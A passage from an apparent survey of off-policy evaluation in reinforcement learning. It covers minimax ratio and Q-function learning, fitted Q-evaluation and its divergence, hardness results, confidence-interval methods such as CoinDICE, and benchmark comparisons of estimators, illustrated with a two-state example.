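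The doubly robust estimate needs only one of the two functions to be realizable, but another condition must also hold. For example, if the weight class contains w, the critics that test the weights must include the difference between each candidate for Q^π and the true Q^π.

### A correct value from the wrong function

If the critic class in the two-state example consists of all combinations of a constant and Q^π, the quadratic penalty gives weights of 4/3 at both pairs in state 1 and 2/3 at both pairs in state 2. These weights give the correct value of 1/3, even though the true weights are 0 and 8/3 in state 1, and 0 and 4/3 in state 2.

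Such weights are reliable only for rewards whose Q-functions are in the critic class. If the analyst reuses them to estimate how often the target policy stays, the estimate is 1/2, although the policy never stays. The true occupancy ratio has the advantage of working for any quantity in the logs, but the fitted weights have this advantage only if the critic class contains each quantity's Q-function.

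Q-functions can go wrong in the same way. Uehara and colleagues give an example in which the only test weight is the true ratio and the candidates are all functions of the form aQ^π + b, where a and b are constants. In the two-state environment, the candidate 4/3 − Q^π passes. It equals 2/3 at (1, switch) and 0 at (2, switch), so it ranks state 2 below state 1 when the opposite is true. The policy value is still right, because the process starts in state 1 and 0.5 · 2/3 = 1/3.

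Recovering the ratio itself requires a completeness condition. Suppose that for every candidate ζ, the critic class contains some multiple c of its flow violation, f = c · (Bζ − ζ). Then

L_0(f,ζ) = c · E_D[ ( Bζ − ζ )² ]

This is zero only if ζ satisfies every flow constraint. Uehara and colleagues (2021) prove that if the weight class also contains the true ratio, the fitted weights nearly satisfy the constraints. For simple classes, the typical violation falls as n^(−1/4), and a suitable penalty on the critics makes it fall faster.

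Small violations can still leave large errors in the ratio. To bound those errors directly, the paper requires each candidate to have a critic f for which γP^πf − f equals a constant times the error ζ − w. The Lagrangian then equals the same constant times the average squared error.

Both conditions link the two classes. Enlarging the weight class adds candidates whose violations the existing critics may not detect.

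### Why not use the richest possible critic?

A richer critic class can increase estimation error, since the critic that maximizes the objective can fit noise in the logs. Uehara and colleagues give an extreme example in which the critic depends on the whole history of an episode instead of the current state. The only correct weights for minimax weight learning are then the cumulative products of action ratios used in step-wise importance sampling. These weights bring back the curse of horizon, even though the environment is Markov and a smaller critic class would have avoided it.

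The same thing happens for the Q-function. If the test weights include every function whose average square is within a given bound, the largest violation becomes the root mean squared Bellman residual. Estimating that residual from single transitions brings back the double-sampling problem.

### What fitted Q-evaluation needs

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates Q without a critic. It starts with some Q, computes r + γQ(s′,a′) for each record, fits a new Q to these targets by least squares, and repeats. Each fit has to approximate the exact Bellman update R + γP^πQ, so the standard theory requires Bellman completeness, meaning that the update of every function in the class must also be in the class.

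FQE can diverge even when its function class contains Q^π, as it did in the first test of FORE. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this can happen even with unlimited data, exact regression and a single feature. It can also happen in the two-state environment. Set every reward to zero, so that Q^π is zero, and let the class contain all multiples θφ of a feature φ that is 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. The class then contains Q^π, at θ = 0. Suppose that 94% of the records are (1, switch) and each other pair has 2%. The regression mostly fits (1, switch), where the target is 0.5 · 3θ = 1.5θ. The few records from state 2 reduce the new θ, but each round still multiplies θ by 1.17. After 20 rounds the error is about 22 times as large as at the start.

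Enlarging the function class can break Bellman completeness, but not realizability. With zero rewards, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, because the Bellman update of zero is zero. Adding the multiples of φ breaks completeness, since the updates of the new functions aren't multiples of φ. A larger network therefore may not improve an FQE estimate that looks poor.

A finite table is always complete. A linear class is complete if the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in its features, as in a linear MDP. With a complete linear class, the logs only have to cover the directions in feature space that the target policy uses, so FQE can work even if some state-action pairs are missing from the logs.

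LSTDQ, the least-squares method from earlier, avoids the repeated regressions by solving for the fixed point directly. It requires Q^π to be linear in the features and the matrix M to be safely invertible. In the diverging example, M is −0.22, so LSTDQ gives the correct answer of zero. But Jiang and Xie note that the condition on M is hard to interpret unless the logs come from the target policy.

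### What no method can do with Q^π alone

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could succeed whenever the class contains Q^π and the logs are good. Three results limit this hope.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study problems with H steps and d known features. They assume the Q-functions of all policies, not just the target policy, are linear in these features, and the logs cover all directions of feature space as evenly as possible. In the worst case, any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a value within a constant error with probability 0.9. For 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion records. With a single step, ordinary least squares would be accurate under the same assumptions.

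Their hard environments are small, with two actions and a number of states proportional to d·H. One has deterministic moves and noisy rewards, and the other has random moves and a reward at only two states in the last step. In both, small estimation errors grow geometrically as the algorithm works back from the last step to the first. If each step multiplied the error by √(d/2), offsetting that growth would take (d/2)^H records, because sampling error falls only as 1/√n.

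Covering every feature direction is a weaker condition than covering every pair. Amortila, Jiang and Xie showed in 2020 that with discounted rewards, two states and one feature are enough to make the value unlearnable from any amount of data. In the running example, suppose the target policy switches in state 1 and stays in state 2, the reward in state 2 is an unknown number x, and the logs contain only (1, switch). Then Q^π is x at (1, switch) and 2x at (2, stay). A feature equal to 1 at the first pair and 2 at the second represents Q^π for every x, and the logs cover the only feature direction. But the policy's value is x/2, and the logs contain no reward from state 2 to determine x. LSTDQ fails too, because M is 1 − 0.5 · 2 = 0.

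These results left open the case where the logs cover every pair the policy visits, with a bounded ratio. Jiang and Xie report that Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu settled it in 2021 by proving that a class containing Q^π is still not enough. In outline, the environment in their proof has very many states, and the policy's first action leads to a hidden subset of them. To learn what happens next, the analyst has to match records that arrive at a state with records that leave it. Such matches are rare unless the number of records grows with a power of the number of states.

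None of the three results applies to an analyst who also has a suitable class containing the occupancy ratio. The minimax methods use this additional knowledge to get their guarantees.

### Dropping completeness

Recent methods use a realizable ratio to recover whole functions without a completeness condition. FORE needs only a class that contains the ratio, along with the coverage and positivity conditions from earlier sections.

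Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, use the ratio to stabilise FQE. They keep its targets and weight each record in the regression by how often the target policy would visit that pair. The weights come from an occupancy d_β with its own discount factor β, which starts from the logged states with π choosing the first action. To see why this works, let e be the difference between two candidate Q-functions:

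1. After one exact Bellman update, the difference is γP^πe. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the average of (γP^πe)² under d_β is at most γ² times the average of e² one step later.
2. By the flow constraint, d_β is (1−β) times the starts plus β times the arrivals, so no pair is more than 1/β times as common one step later. The average squared difference therefore changes by a factor of at most γ²/β.
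3. Regression with the same weights onto a closed convex class can't increase the distance between two functions.

Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most γ/√β, which is below 1 if β exceeds γ². Ordinary FQE lacks the second step, because a pair that is rare in the logs can be common one step later. In the diverging example, (2, switch) makes up 2% of the logs but follows 96% of the records. Weighting with β = γ = 0.5 reduces the multiplier there from 1.17 to 0.40, below the bound of 0.71.

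This stability depends on good weights, which the analyst must estimate first. Errors in the weights matter less when the Q class is nearly complete or contains Q^π. If the class does not contain Q^π, the method can multiply the smallest possible approximation error by up to 1/(1−γ/√β), or about 200 at β = γ = 0.99. A larger β lowers this factor but can make the weights more variable.

A convex class must also contain every weighted average of its members, and the class of ordinary neural networks of a fixed size does not. The theory therefore doesn't cover the function class that most analysts would use.

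Combining the method with FORE gives consistent estimates of both Q^π and the ratio if each lies in its function class and coverage holds. Under the same two realizability conditions, minimax learning guarantees only the estimate of the policy's value. We can't confirm from the logs that either class contains the true function. The ratio may be harder to model than Q^π because it depends on how the logs were collected as well as on the target policy.

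In the table, "bounded ratio" means that the logs cover every pair the target policy visits and that w has a finite upper limit.

| Method | What the classes must contain | What the logs must cover | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax weight learning | The ratio, and Q^π as an average of critics | Bounded ratio | Value, with error of order 1/√n for simple classes |
| Minimax Q-function learning | Q^π, and the ratio as an average of test weights | Bounded ratio | Value, with error of order 1/√n for simple classes |
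| Minimax weight learning with a complete critic | The ratio, and a multiple of every candidate's flow violation | Bounded ratio | Weights that nearly satisfy the flow constraints |
| FQE | The Bellman update of every function in the class | Bounded ratio at each step of the target policy | Value, with error of order 1/√n for simple classes |
| LSTDQ | Q^π, as a linear function of the features | M safely invertible | Q^π and value |
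| FORE | The ratio, positive wherever there are data | The starts and one step of π from every record, with few extreme ratios | Ratio and value |
| Occupancy-weighted FQE with FORE | The ratio, and Q^π in a closed convex class | As for FORE | Q^π, ratio and value |
| Any method | Q-functions of all policies, linear in known features | Every feature direction | None without exponentially many records in the worst case |
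| Any method | Q^π only | Bounded ratio | None unless the records grow with the number of states, in the worst case |

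## How can an error range be put around the estimate?

Suppose first that an analyst knows the exact weights in the two-state example. Each record then contributes w·r to the estimate. This contribution is 4/3 for the pair (2, switch), which makes up a quarter of the logs, and zero for every other pair. Its variance is 1/4 · 16/9 − 1/9 = 1/3, so with 1,000 independent records the standard error of the estimate is about 0.018. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 1/3 ± 0.036. If the analyst repeated this on many datasets, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

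In practice the analyst has to learn the weights, which adds other errors:

| Source of error | Case from the two-state environment | Do more records help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The logs happen to contain too many (2, switch) records | Yes |
| Fitting the ratio or Q | The fitted weights differ by chance from 8/3 and 4/3 | Yes, perhaps slowly |
| Function class | Critics that ignore the action give 0.30 | No |
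| Optimisation | Training stops before it reaches the saddle point | No |
| Broken data assumptions | A hidden coin flip gives 0.273 when the truth is 0.2 | No |

The interval above covers only the first. The methods below cover more, but none of them covers the last.

### The lowest possible variance

The doubly robust estimate can give a much narrower interval from the same 1,000 records. It averages ζ times the Bellman residual, r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), over the records and adds the initial-state term. The environment in the two-state example is deterministic, so if Q is exact, every residual is zero. The estimate is then 1/3 for any logs, with zero variance.

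In a random environment, the residuals vary even when Q is exact. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that this variation limits how accurate an estimate can be. Their efficiency bound is

E_D[ w(s,a)² · ( r + γV^π(s′) − Q^π(s,a) )² ]

where V^π(s′) is the average of Q^π over π's actions in s′. With n independent records, the mean squared error of a regular estimator can't fall below this number divided by n in large samples. "Regular" rules out estimators that behave erratically when the environment changes by an undetectable amount. The formula assumes a known initial distribution. If the analyst has only a sample of initial states, the bound gains a term for how much the value varies between them.

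In the random version of the example, "switch" leads to each state with probability 1/2, the correct weights are 3 and 1, and the true value is 0.25. The residuals are +0.25 or −0.25, so the bound is 1/4 · (9 + 1) · 1/16 = 0.156. Reweighting the rewards with the exact ratio gives a variance of 0.188. With 1,000 records, the interval is ±0.025 at the bound and ±0.027 with reweighting.

Kallus and Uehara show that knowing the logger's action probabilities doesn't lower the bound, so in large samples a behaviour-agnostic method can be as accurate as one that uses those probabilities.

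Giving up the Markov property raises the bound much more, and the bound can be infinite for estimators that allow each step to depend on the whole history. In the random example with a coin-flipping logger, this happens once γ reaches 1/√2, where the trajectory weights start to outgrow the discount. Refining importance sampling cannot avoid this without assuming more about the environment. Even when the bound is finite, the error of such estimators falls with the number of trajectories, whereas the Markov bound falls with the number of transitions.

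### Fitting and averaging on different records

To approach the bound, an analyst has to replace the exact ζ and Q with fitted ones. If the same records serve for both fitting and averaging, the fitted functions may have adapted to the noise in those records, and this error need not average out. Cross-fitting avoids the problem:

1. Split the trajectories into two halves.
2. Fit ζ and Q separately on each half.
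3. Compute each record's contribution using the functions fitted on the other half.
4. Average the contributions, and use their standard deviation to calculate the standard error.

Kallus and Uehara's estimator reaches the efficiency bound even if both functions converge slowly. Because the estimator is doubly robust, only the product of their errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n, which happens, for instance, if each error shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4). Any machine-learning method that converges this fast can be used to estimate the functions. Van der Laan and Kallus prove an error bound of the same product form for a doubly robust estimate that uses FORE's ratio.

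If the errors don't shrink, the interval can miss the true value too often. Suppose ζ and Q in the original example both stay 10% too high, so the estimate averages 0.330 instead of the true 1/3. The contributions have a standard deviation of 0.064. With 1,000 records the interval is about ±0.004 and contains 1/3 only 62% of the time. With 10,000 records it is about ±0.001 and almost never contains 1/3. More data makes the coverage worse here because the interval narrows around a biased estimate.

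### CoinDICE: a range of reweighted datasets

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) builds an interval directly from the DICE saddle-point problem. It computes the policy's value for many slightly reweighted versions of the logs and reports the range of those values.

The first step is to reduce the number of flow constraints. The analyst chooses features φ_1, …, φ_k of the state-action pair and requires only that, for each feature,

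(1−γ) · E[ φ_j(s_0,a_0) ] + E_D[ ζ(s,a) · ( γφ_j(s′,a′) − φ_j(s,a) ) ] = 0

This is the reward-free Lagrangian with φ_j as the critic. The method takes the non-negative ζ with the highest reweighted reward among those that satisfy these k constraints. Using one feature per state-action pair recovers the original program. With fewer features, the value can be too high, but if the features can represent a constant, the excess is at most twice the largest error of their best approximation to Q^π. With only a constant feature, the value in the two-state example is 1 instead of 1/3, as it was with constant critics. The bound on the excess here is 4/3, because Q^π ranges from 1/3 to 5/3 and the best constant, 1, has a largest error of 2/3.

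The second step is to reweight the records. Let u_i be the share of record i, which is 1/n in the actual logs. The method allows any shares that are non-negative, sum to one and satisfy

(1/n) · Σ_i ( n·u_i − 1 )² ≤ ξ/n

The left-hand side is a chi-squared divergence, and some other f-divergences also work. For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Statisticians call this approach generalised empirical likelihood.

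Each reweighted dataset has its own ζ. In the original example, making (2, switch) more common lowers its weight, so every reweighting gives 1/3 and the interval has zero width, consistent with the efficiency bound. In the random version, suppose 1,000 records are split equally among the four pairs, and half of the switches from each state succeed in changing the state. The interval then runs from about 0.225 to 0.274. At the upper end, 56% of switches from state 1 and 48% of those from state 2 succeed in the reweighted logs.

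Nobody can try every reweighting, so the third step finds the two ends by optimisation. Write ℓ_i for record i's term in the full Lagrangian:

ℓ_i = (1−γ) · Q(s_0,a_0) + ζ(s,a) · ( r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )

- The lower end is the minimum over Q, of the maximum over ζ ≥ 0, of the minimum over u, of Σ_i u_i ℓ_i.
- The upper end is the maximum over ζ ≥ 0, of the minimum over Q, of the maximum over u, of the same sum.

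With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the shares in the best u are proportional to e^(ℓ_i/λ) for the upper end and e^(−ℓ_i/λ) for the lower end, with λ chosen so that the divergence equals its allowed limit. The algorithm takes several gradient steps on Q and ζ, updates the shares, and repeats. A bootstrap would instead resample the logs many times and solve the problem again for each sample.

### What CoinDICE guarantees

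As the number of records grows, the probability that the interval contains the true value approaches the stated level. Dai and colleagues prove this under several assumptions:

- The transitions are independent.
- The saddle point is unique.
- The true ratio is bounded and belongs to the class of functions allowed for ζ.
- The features are bounded, smooth and able to represent Q^π.

Even the two-state example has no unique saddle point, because Q can take many values at the "stay" pairs, but this causes no problems there. Learning the features during training, as a neural network does, violates the conditions of the proof.

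A second theorem covers finite samples, but its intervals are very wide because it adds a margin of order 1/n to each end and needs a much larger ξ. With 1,000 records and two function classes whose VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) is 5, ξ would have to rise from 3.84 to more than 2,000. Dai and colleagues used the large-sample version in their experiments.

"CoinDICE: Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation" compares CoinDICE with three intervals based on step-wise importance sampling, one using a concentration inequality, one Student's t-test and one the bootstrap. For each setting, it draws 200 datasets and counts how many of each method's intervals contain the true value.

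| Task | Data and policies | Result for CoinDICE |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Target picks the better arm 95% of the time, the logger 55% | Coverage close to the stated level, with especially narrow intervals |
| FrozenLake, a very random grid world | Trajectories of 100 steps; target's value 0.74, logger's 0.24 | More accurate coverage and narrower intervals than the rivals |
| Taxi, with 2,000 states | Trajectories of 500 steps | The same |
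| Reacher, with neural networks | 25 trajectories of 100 steps | Better coverage than the rivals, but short of the stated level |

The paper plots coverage and width as curves and doesn't list the numbers. In the bandit task, the t-test and the bootstrap also had nearly correct coverage, except when data were scarce, but their coverage was much worse in the tasks with many steps.

The Reacher result is weaker than it looks because Dai and colleagues measured coverage against the median estimate of a large ensemble of networks trained on logged data, not against the policy's actual value. This comparison leaves out any error the networks share, so the test can't show whether the intervals allow for a poor function class. Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall in coverage to incomplete optimisation.

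### When a function class may be wrong

The width of a CoinDICE interval reflects sampling error. Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, construct an interval whose width reflects the error from the function class instead. By double robustness, L(Q^π,ζ) = ρ(π) for any ζ, so if the class for Q contains Q^π, the true value must lie between the smallest and largest L(Q,ζ) over that class. Any ζ gives a valid interval, so we can search for the ζ that makes it narrow:

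- A = the minimum over ζ of the maximum over Q of L(Q,ζ)
- B = the maximum over ζ of the minimum over Q of L(Q,ζ)

The value then lies between B and A. If the class for ζ also contains the true ratio, the interval shrinks to a point.

The same argument works with the roles of Q and ζ exchanged. If the class for ζ contains the true ratio w, then L(Q,w) = ρ(π) for any Q, and we can search for the best Q. When both classes are convex, this interval has the same ends in reverse order, so the value lies between A and B if either class is right. The analyst can take the smaller number as the lower limit without knowing which class is right. If one class is right, the analyst can also tell from the order of A and B which one is wrong.

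Three cases from the two-state example show how this works:

| Candidates for Q | Candidates for ζ | A | B | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θQ^π, with θ from 0 to 2 | 1 everywhere | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 to 1/2, contains 1/3 |
| Zero everywhere | t·w, with t from 0 to 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 to 2/3, contains 1/3 |
| Zero everywhere | 1 everywhere | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 only, misses 1/3 |

In the last row both classes are wrong, and the interval has zero width around an answer that is 50% too high. So a narrow interval isn't evidence that either class is right. Jiang and Huang say users shouldn't take such intervals at face value in applications, because the data can't confirm the assumption behind the intervals.

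The main theory assumes unlimited data. In tests on Cartpole with neural networks, the interval's two ends changed places as the Q network grew, as predicted. With few records, the interval often missed the true value. With bootstrapping, it contained the true value in every trial and was only moderately wider.

### Covering sampling error and a poor ratio together

Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, combine both kinds of error in an interval that holds for any number of records. It assumes that the class for Q contains Q^π. For any ζ, and with averages over the actual logs, the true value equals

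E_D[ ζ·r ] + L_0(Q^π,ζ) − E_D[ ζ(s,a) · ( r + γQ^π(s′,a′) − Q^π(s,a) ) ]

The first term is the dual estimate, which the analyst can compute. The second is at most the largest flow violation over the class for Q. The third is noise, because the residuals of Q^π average zero. Feng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the noise is at most ε_n·‖ζ‖, where ‖ζ‖ measures the size of ζ in a kernel class and

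ε_n = √( 2c · log(2/δ) / n )

Here c is an upper bound on the squared residual of Q^π, multiplied by the kernel's largest value. The interval is the dual estimate plus or minus the bounds on the other two terms.

This is the dual form of their bound. The primal form takes the highest and lowest values of (1−γ) · E[Q(s_0,a_0)] among all Q whose residuals are small enough to be consistent with the data. It can be slightly tighter, but it is valid only if the search finds the true maximum and minimum, which takes a lot of computation with many records. The dual form is valid for any ζ, so poor training or a poor class for ζ can only widen the interval. This is useful because the ratio is hard to learn.

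In the random two-state example, with the same 1,000 records as before and one parameter per pair, the sample ratio satisfies every flow constraint and the middle term is zero. At 95% confidence, ε_n is 0.021 and ‖ζ‖ is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, so the interval is 0.25 ± 0.068. This is nearly three times as wide as CoinDICE's, even though the calculation uses the exact limit of 0.25 on the residuals and an analyst would have to use a more cautious one.

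The assumption about Q^π is necessary because, with no restriction on Q, the interval is infinite unless the logged states include essentially every possible starting state. However, the analyst can reject the assumption if no Q in the class has residuals on the logged data small enough to be consistent with the noise limit. The probability of rejecting it wrongly is at most δ.

Feng and colleagues tested 90% intervals on an inverted pendulum, Cartpole and a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with 50 trials each. Their intervals always contained the true value and were much narrower than those from importance sampling with a concentration inequality. But they were very conservative, as the failure rate stayed near zero even when the allowed rate was high. A bootstrap of fitted Q-evaluation gave narrower intervals, but they missed the true value far more than 10% of the time, and in every trial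 of one task.

### Long trajectories

Logged transitions usually come from trajectories, where neighbouring records resemble each other. Jiang and Xie describe the assumption that transitions are independent as a standard simplification, and note that a full analysis has to account for dependence within trajectories.

Suppose the logger and the target policy both stay with probability 0.9 in the two-state environment, and half of the starts are in each state. Every weight is then 1, so the estimate is the average reward. In one trajectory of 1,000 steps, the process remains in each state for about ten steps at a time, so consecutive records are not independent. The correct 95% range is ±0.093, three times as wide as the ±0.031 given by the formula for independent records.

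Using Q can remove this problem. The residual of Q^π at each new record averages zero given everything that happened earlier, which makes the residuals a martingale difference sequence. Residuals from different records are therefore uncorrelated, and the martingale property lets Feng and colleagues do without independence. Their proof requires only that each reward and next state follow the environment's probabilities, given the current pair and all earlier records. The logger can change its policy over time or react to past results, but hidden information that affects both actions and outcomes still breaks the guarantee.

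The assumption doesn't guarantee a narrow interval, since 1,000 copies of one transition would satisfy it. For the width to shrink as 1/√n, the logs must also keep covering what the target policy does. Kallus and Uehara show that a single trajectory can be enough to reach the efficiency bound if it "mixes", meaning that distant steps are nearly independent. Dai and colleagues say that CoinDICE extends to this case, but their proof is for independent records.

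The analyst can use a bootstrap, resampling whole trajectories, or blocks of consecutive steps if there is only one trajectory, to preserve the dependence between steps. Feng and colleagues point out that the bootstrap's guarantees usually hold only for large samples.

*PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to construct intervals using both real and synthetic data. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of the environment in the bootstrap, for problems with finitely many states and actions.

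## How accurate have the estimates been in tests?

A confidence interval can leave out errors from the function class, the training or the data. Tests that compare an estimate with the policy's known value include all of these errors. Nearly all such tests use simulators. Researchers log data with one policy, estimate a second policy's value from the logs, and then run the second policy many times to measure its actual value.

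### Why the measures can disagree

Researchers score estimates in three main ways. Absolute or squared error measures how far an estimate is from the true value. Rank correlation compares the ranking of policies by estimated value with their ranking by true value. It is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Regret is how much true value an analyst loses by picking the policy with the highest estimate instead of the one with the highest true value.

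The table compares the true values of three policies in the two-state example with estimates from two imaginary estimators. One policy flips a coin at every step, one always switches, and one switches to state 2 and then stays there.

| | Coin flip | Always switch | Switch, then stay | Average error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | | | |
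| Estimator A | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimator B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −1 | 0.25 |

Estimator B has a fifth of A's error but gives the worst policy the highest estimate. Two estimators can also have the same rank correlation but different regret. If one swaps only the two worst policies and the other swaps only the two best, both have a rank correlation of 0.5, but the first has no regret and the second has a regret of 0.17.

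A good ranking is enough for choosing among several policies. But *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that deployment may also require an absolute value, to judge how costly or dangerous the chosen policy would be.

### A comparison of 33 estimators

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran 33 estimators in eight environments, from small graphs to the Atari game Enduro. They varied the amount of data, the horizon and the distance between the two policies, and repeated each experiment ten times. They took the true value from 10,000 runs of the target policy. No estimator was consistently the best. The table shows how often some of the leading estimators came within 10% of the best performer.

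| Estimator | Near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE (mixes doubly robust and Q-based estimates) | 30.0% |
| FQE | 23.7% |
| The 2018 ratio method of Liu and colleagues | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | 17.3% |
| Q(λ) (a multi-step version of FQE) | 15.0% |
| Per-decision importance sampling with normalised weights | 4.7% |

The 2018 method was the only estimator of stationary ratios in the study, which left DualDICE to future work. The results therefore apply to a forerunner of the DICE estimators that uses the behaviour policy's action probabilities. This method did well in small environments with long horizons. When the states were images, a good kernel was hard to choose, and the method could fall behind others. On Enduro, neither this method nor any of the Q-based and model-based ones convincingly beat a plain average of the logged data.

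Voloshin and colleagues also found that, starting from a short horizon and similar policies, a longer horizon made the estimates about 10 times less accurate. A comparable increase in the distance between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate.

### The deep off-policy evaluation benchmark

That study covered only finite sets of actions. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a benchmark focused on continuous control, such as moving simulated robots. Each task has between 10 and 96 target policies, and the true values come from at least 1,000 episodes per policy. The DICE method tested is BestDICE, run with Yang and colleagues' code.

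One half of DOPE uses nine tasks from the RL Unplugged collection. The target policies there learned from the same logs the estimators use, so the logs should cover most of what these policies do. The table compares BestDICE with the better of two FQE versions and the better of two learned models of the environment. Errors are in units of total discounted return at γ = 0.995, so dividing them by 200 converts them to the scale of one step's reward.

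| Task | Error: BestDICE | Error: FQE | Error: model | Rank: BestDICE | Rank: FQE | Rank: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 22.7 | 12.6 | 5.3 | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Cheetah run | 23.4 | 36.5 | 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Finger turn (hard) | 33.5 | 10.2 | 22.9 | −0.22 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Fish swim | 59.5 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid run | 31.4 | 32.4 | 21.0 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
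| Walker stand | 27.6 | 21.5 | 19.1 | −0.11 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Walker walk | 47.3 | 27.6 | 5.1 | −0.58 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Manipulator, insert ball | 103.5 | 9.8 | 17.1 | 0.19 | 0.63 | −0.33 |
| Manipulator, insert peg | 22.8 | 12.7 | 9.7 | −0.35 | −0.23 | 0.47 |
| Median | 31.4 | 12.7 | 9.7 | −0.11 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

BestDICE's median error is about 0.16 on the one-step scale, compared with 0.06 for FQE and 0.05 for the model. It also ranks policies poorly, with a negative rank correlation in six of the nine tasks. On Cheetah run, its error is lower than FQE's, but its rank correlation is close to zero, compared with 0.67 for FQE.

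The accuracy of model-based evaluation depends heavily on the model's design. The model in the table is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the parts of the next state one after another. A plain feed-forward model had a median error of 30.1, about the same as BestDICE. This dependence on design may help explain why Voloshin and colleagues, who fitted their own models, found model-based evaluation among the worst of the direct methods.

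The other half of DOPE uses D4RL data. The target policies learned by acting in the environment, while the logs came from other sources, so coverage is often poorer. This half includes no model-based method, and its version of FQE is the one that did worse on RL Unplugged. The table gives medians over the datasets, with regret scaled so that 1 is the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Method | Error | Rank correlation | Regret |
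|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| BestDICE | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| Variational power method (another ratio estimator) | 586 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Importance sampling | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Importance sampling has the highest median error and the lowest median regret, much like estimator A in the example. Fu and colleagues fitted a behaviour policy to the logs to get the action probabilities for both importance sampling and the doubly robust estimate.

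BestDICE's results vary widely between datasets. Its error is lower than FQE's on 12 of the 39 datasets, including all three for Hopper, a one-legged robot that must learn to hop. With random logs on Hopper, its error is 122 and FQE's is 261. BestDICE does much worse than the other methods on one of the AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal in a large maze. Its error there is 19.6, while none of the others exceeds 1.6. Its rank correlations range from −0.70 on HalfCheetah with random logs to 0.56 on a large two-dimensional maze. These correlations are uncertain, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4.

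### A DICE estimator without the saddle point

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*, asked whether the difficulty lies in the ratio itself or in the way DICE estimators learn it. Their alternative, SR-DICE, starts from the first form of the DualDICE problem, which minimises ½E_D[x²] minus the average of x under d^π. It computes the second average with a "successor representation", which predicts how much of each feature a policy will encounter in the future:

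1. Train a network to turn each state-action pair into a list of features φ(s,a).
2. Learn ψ(s,a), the expected discounted sum of φ when π acts from that pair onwards. This works like learning a Q-function, with φ in place of the reward.
3. Write the ratio as ζ = θ·φ and choose the θ that minimises ½E_D[(θ·φ(s,a))²] − (1−γ) · E[θ·ψ(s_0,a_0)].

The third and last step is a convex quadratic problem with no critic. In the two-state example, if each state-action pair has its own feature, then (1−γ)ψ at the start is the occupancy, which is 2/3 for (1, switch). For that pair, the last step minimises ⅛θ² − ⅔θ, which gives the correct weight of 8/3.

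Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the resulting value estimate is identical to one that never uses a ratio. An analyst could instead fit the reward as a linear function of φ and apply the same coefficients to ψ. Both routes lead to

(1−γ) · E[ψ(s_0,a_0)]ᵀ · E_D[φφᵀ]⁻¹ · E_D[r·φ]

so SR-DICE offers no gain in accuracy for a single policy value. Its benefit is a ratio that the analyst can reuse for other rewards.

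The tests compared SR-DICE with DualDICE, GradientDICE and "deep TD", which learns a neural Q-function from temporal differences and is closely related to FQE. The simplest baseline was the behaviour policy's return. The main tests used a discount factor of 0.99.

| | Robots, easy | Robots, hard | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged steps | 500,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Target policy | Trained policy, noise of 0.1 | Same | Trained policy, no noise |
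| Behaviour policy | Same trained policy, noise of 0.133 | Same trained policy, noise of 0.2, and random actions 20% of the time | Same trained policy, random actions 10% of the time |
| DualDICE and GradientDICE | Worse than SR-DICE, except that GradientDICE matched it on Humanoid | Worse than SR-DICE, and unstable | Diverged |
| Most accurate | Often the behaviour policy's return | Deep TD on every robot | The behaviour policy's return on most games |

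In the easy setting and on Atari, an analyst would often have done better by assuming that the new policy was worth the same as the old one. That assumption is accurate whenever the two policies have similar values, so we can learn little from this comparison about cases where a new policy is much better or worse.

Fujimoto and colleagues also tested the ratios themselves. A correct ratio gives the right average for any reward, so they applied each fitted ratio to 1,000 randomly generated reward functions. SR-DICE was more accurate than DualDICE and GradientDICE for over 80% of them, and for over 98% on Humanoid, which has 376 state variables. This suggests that a ratio can be learned at that scale, and that much of the difficulty comes from solving the saddle-point problem.

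### Why the original papers reported better results

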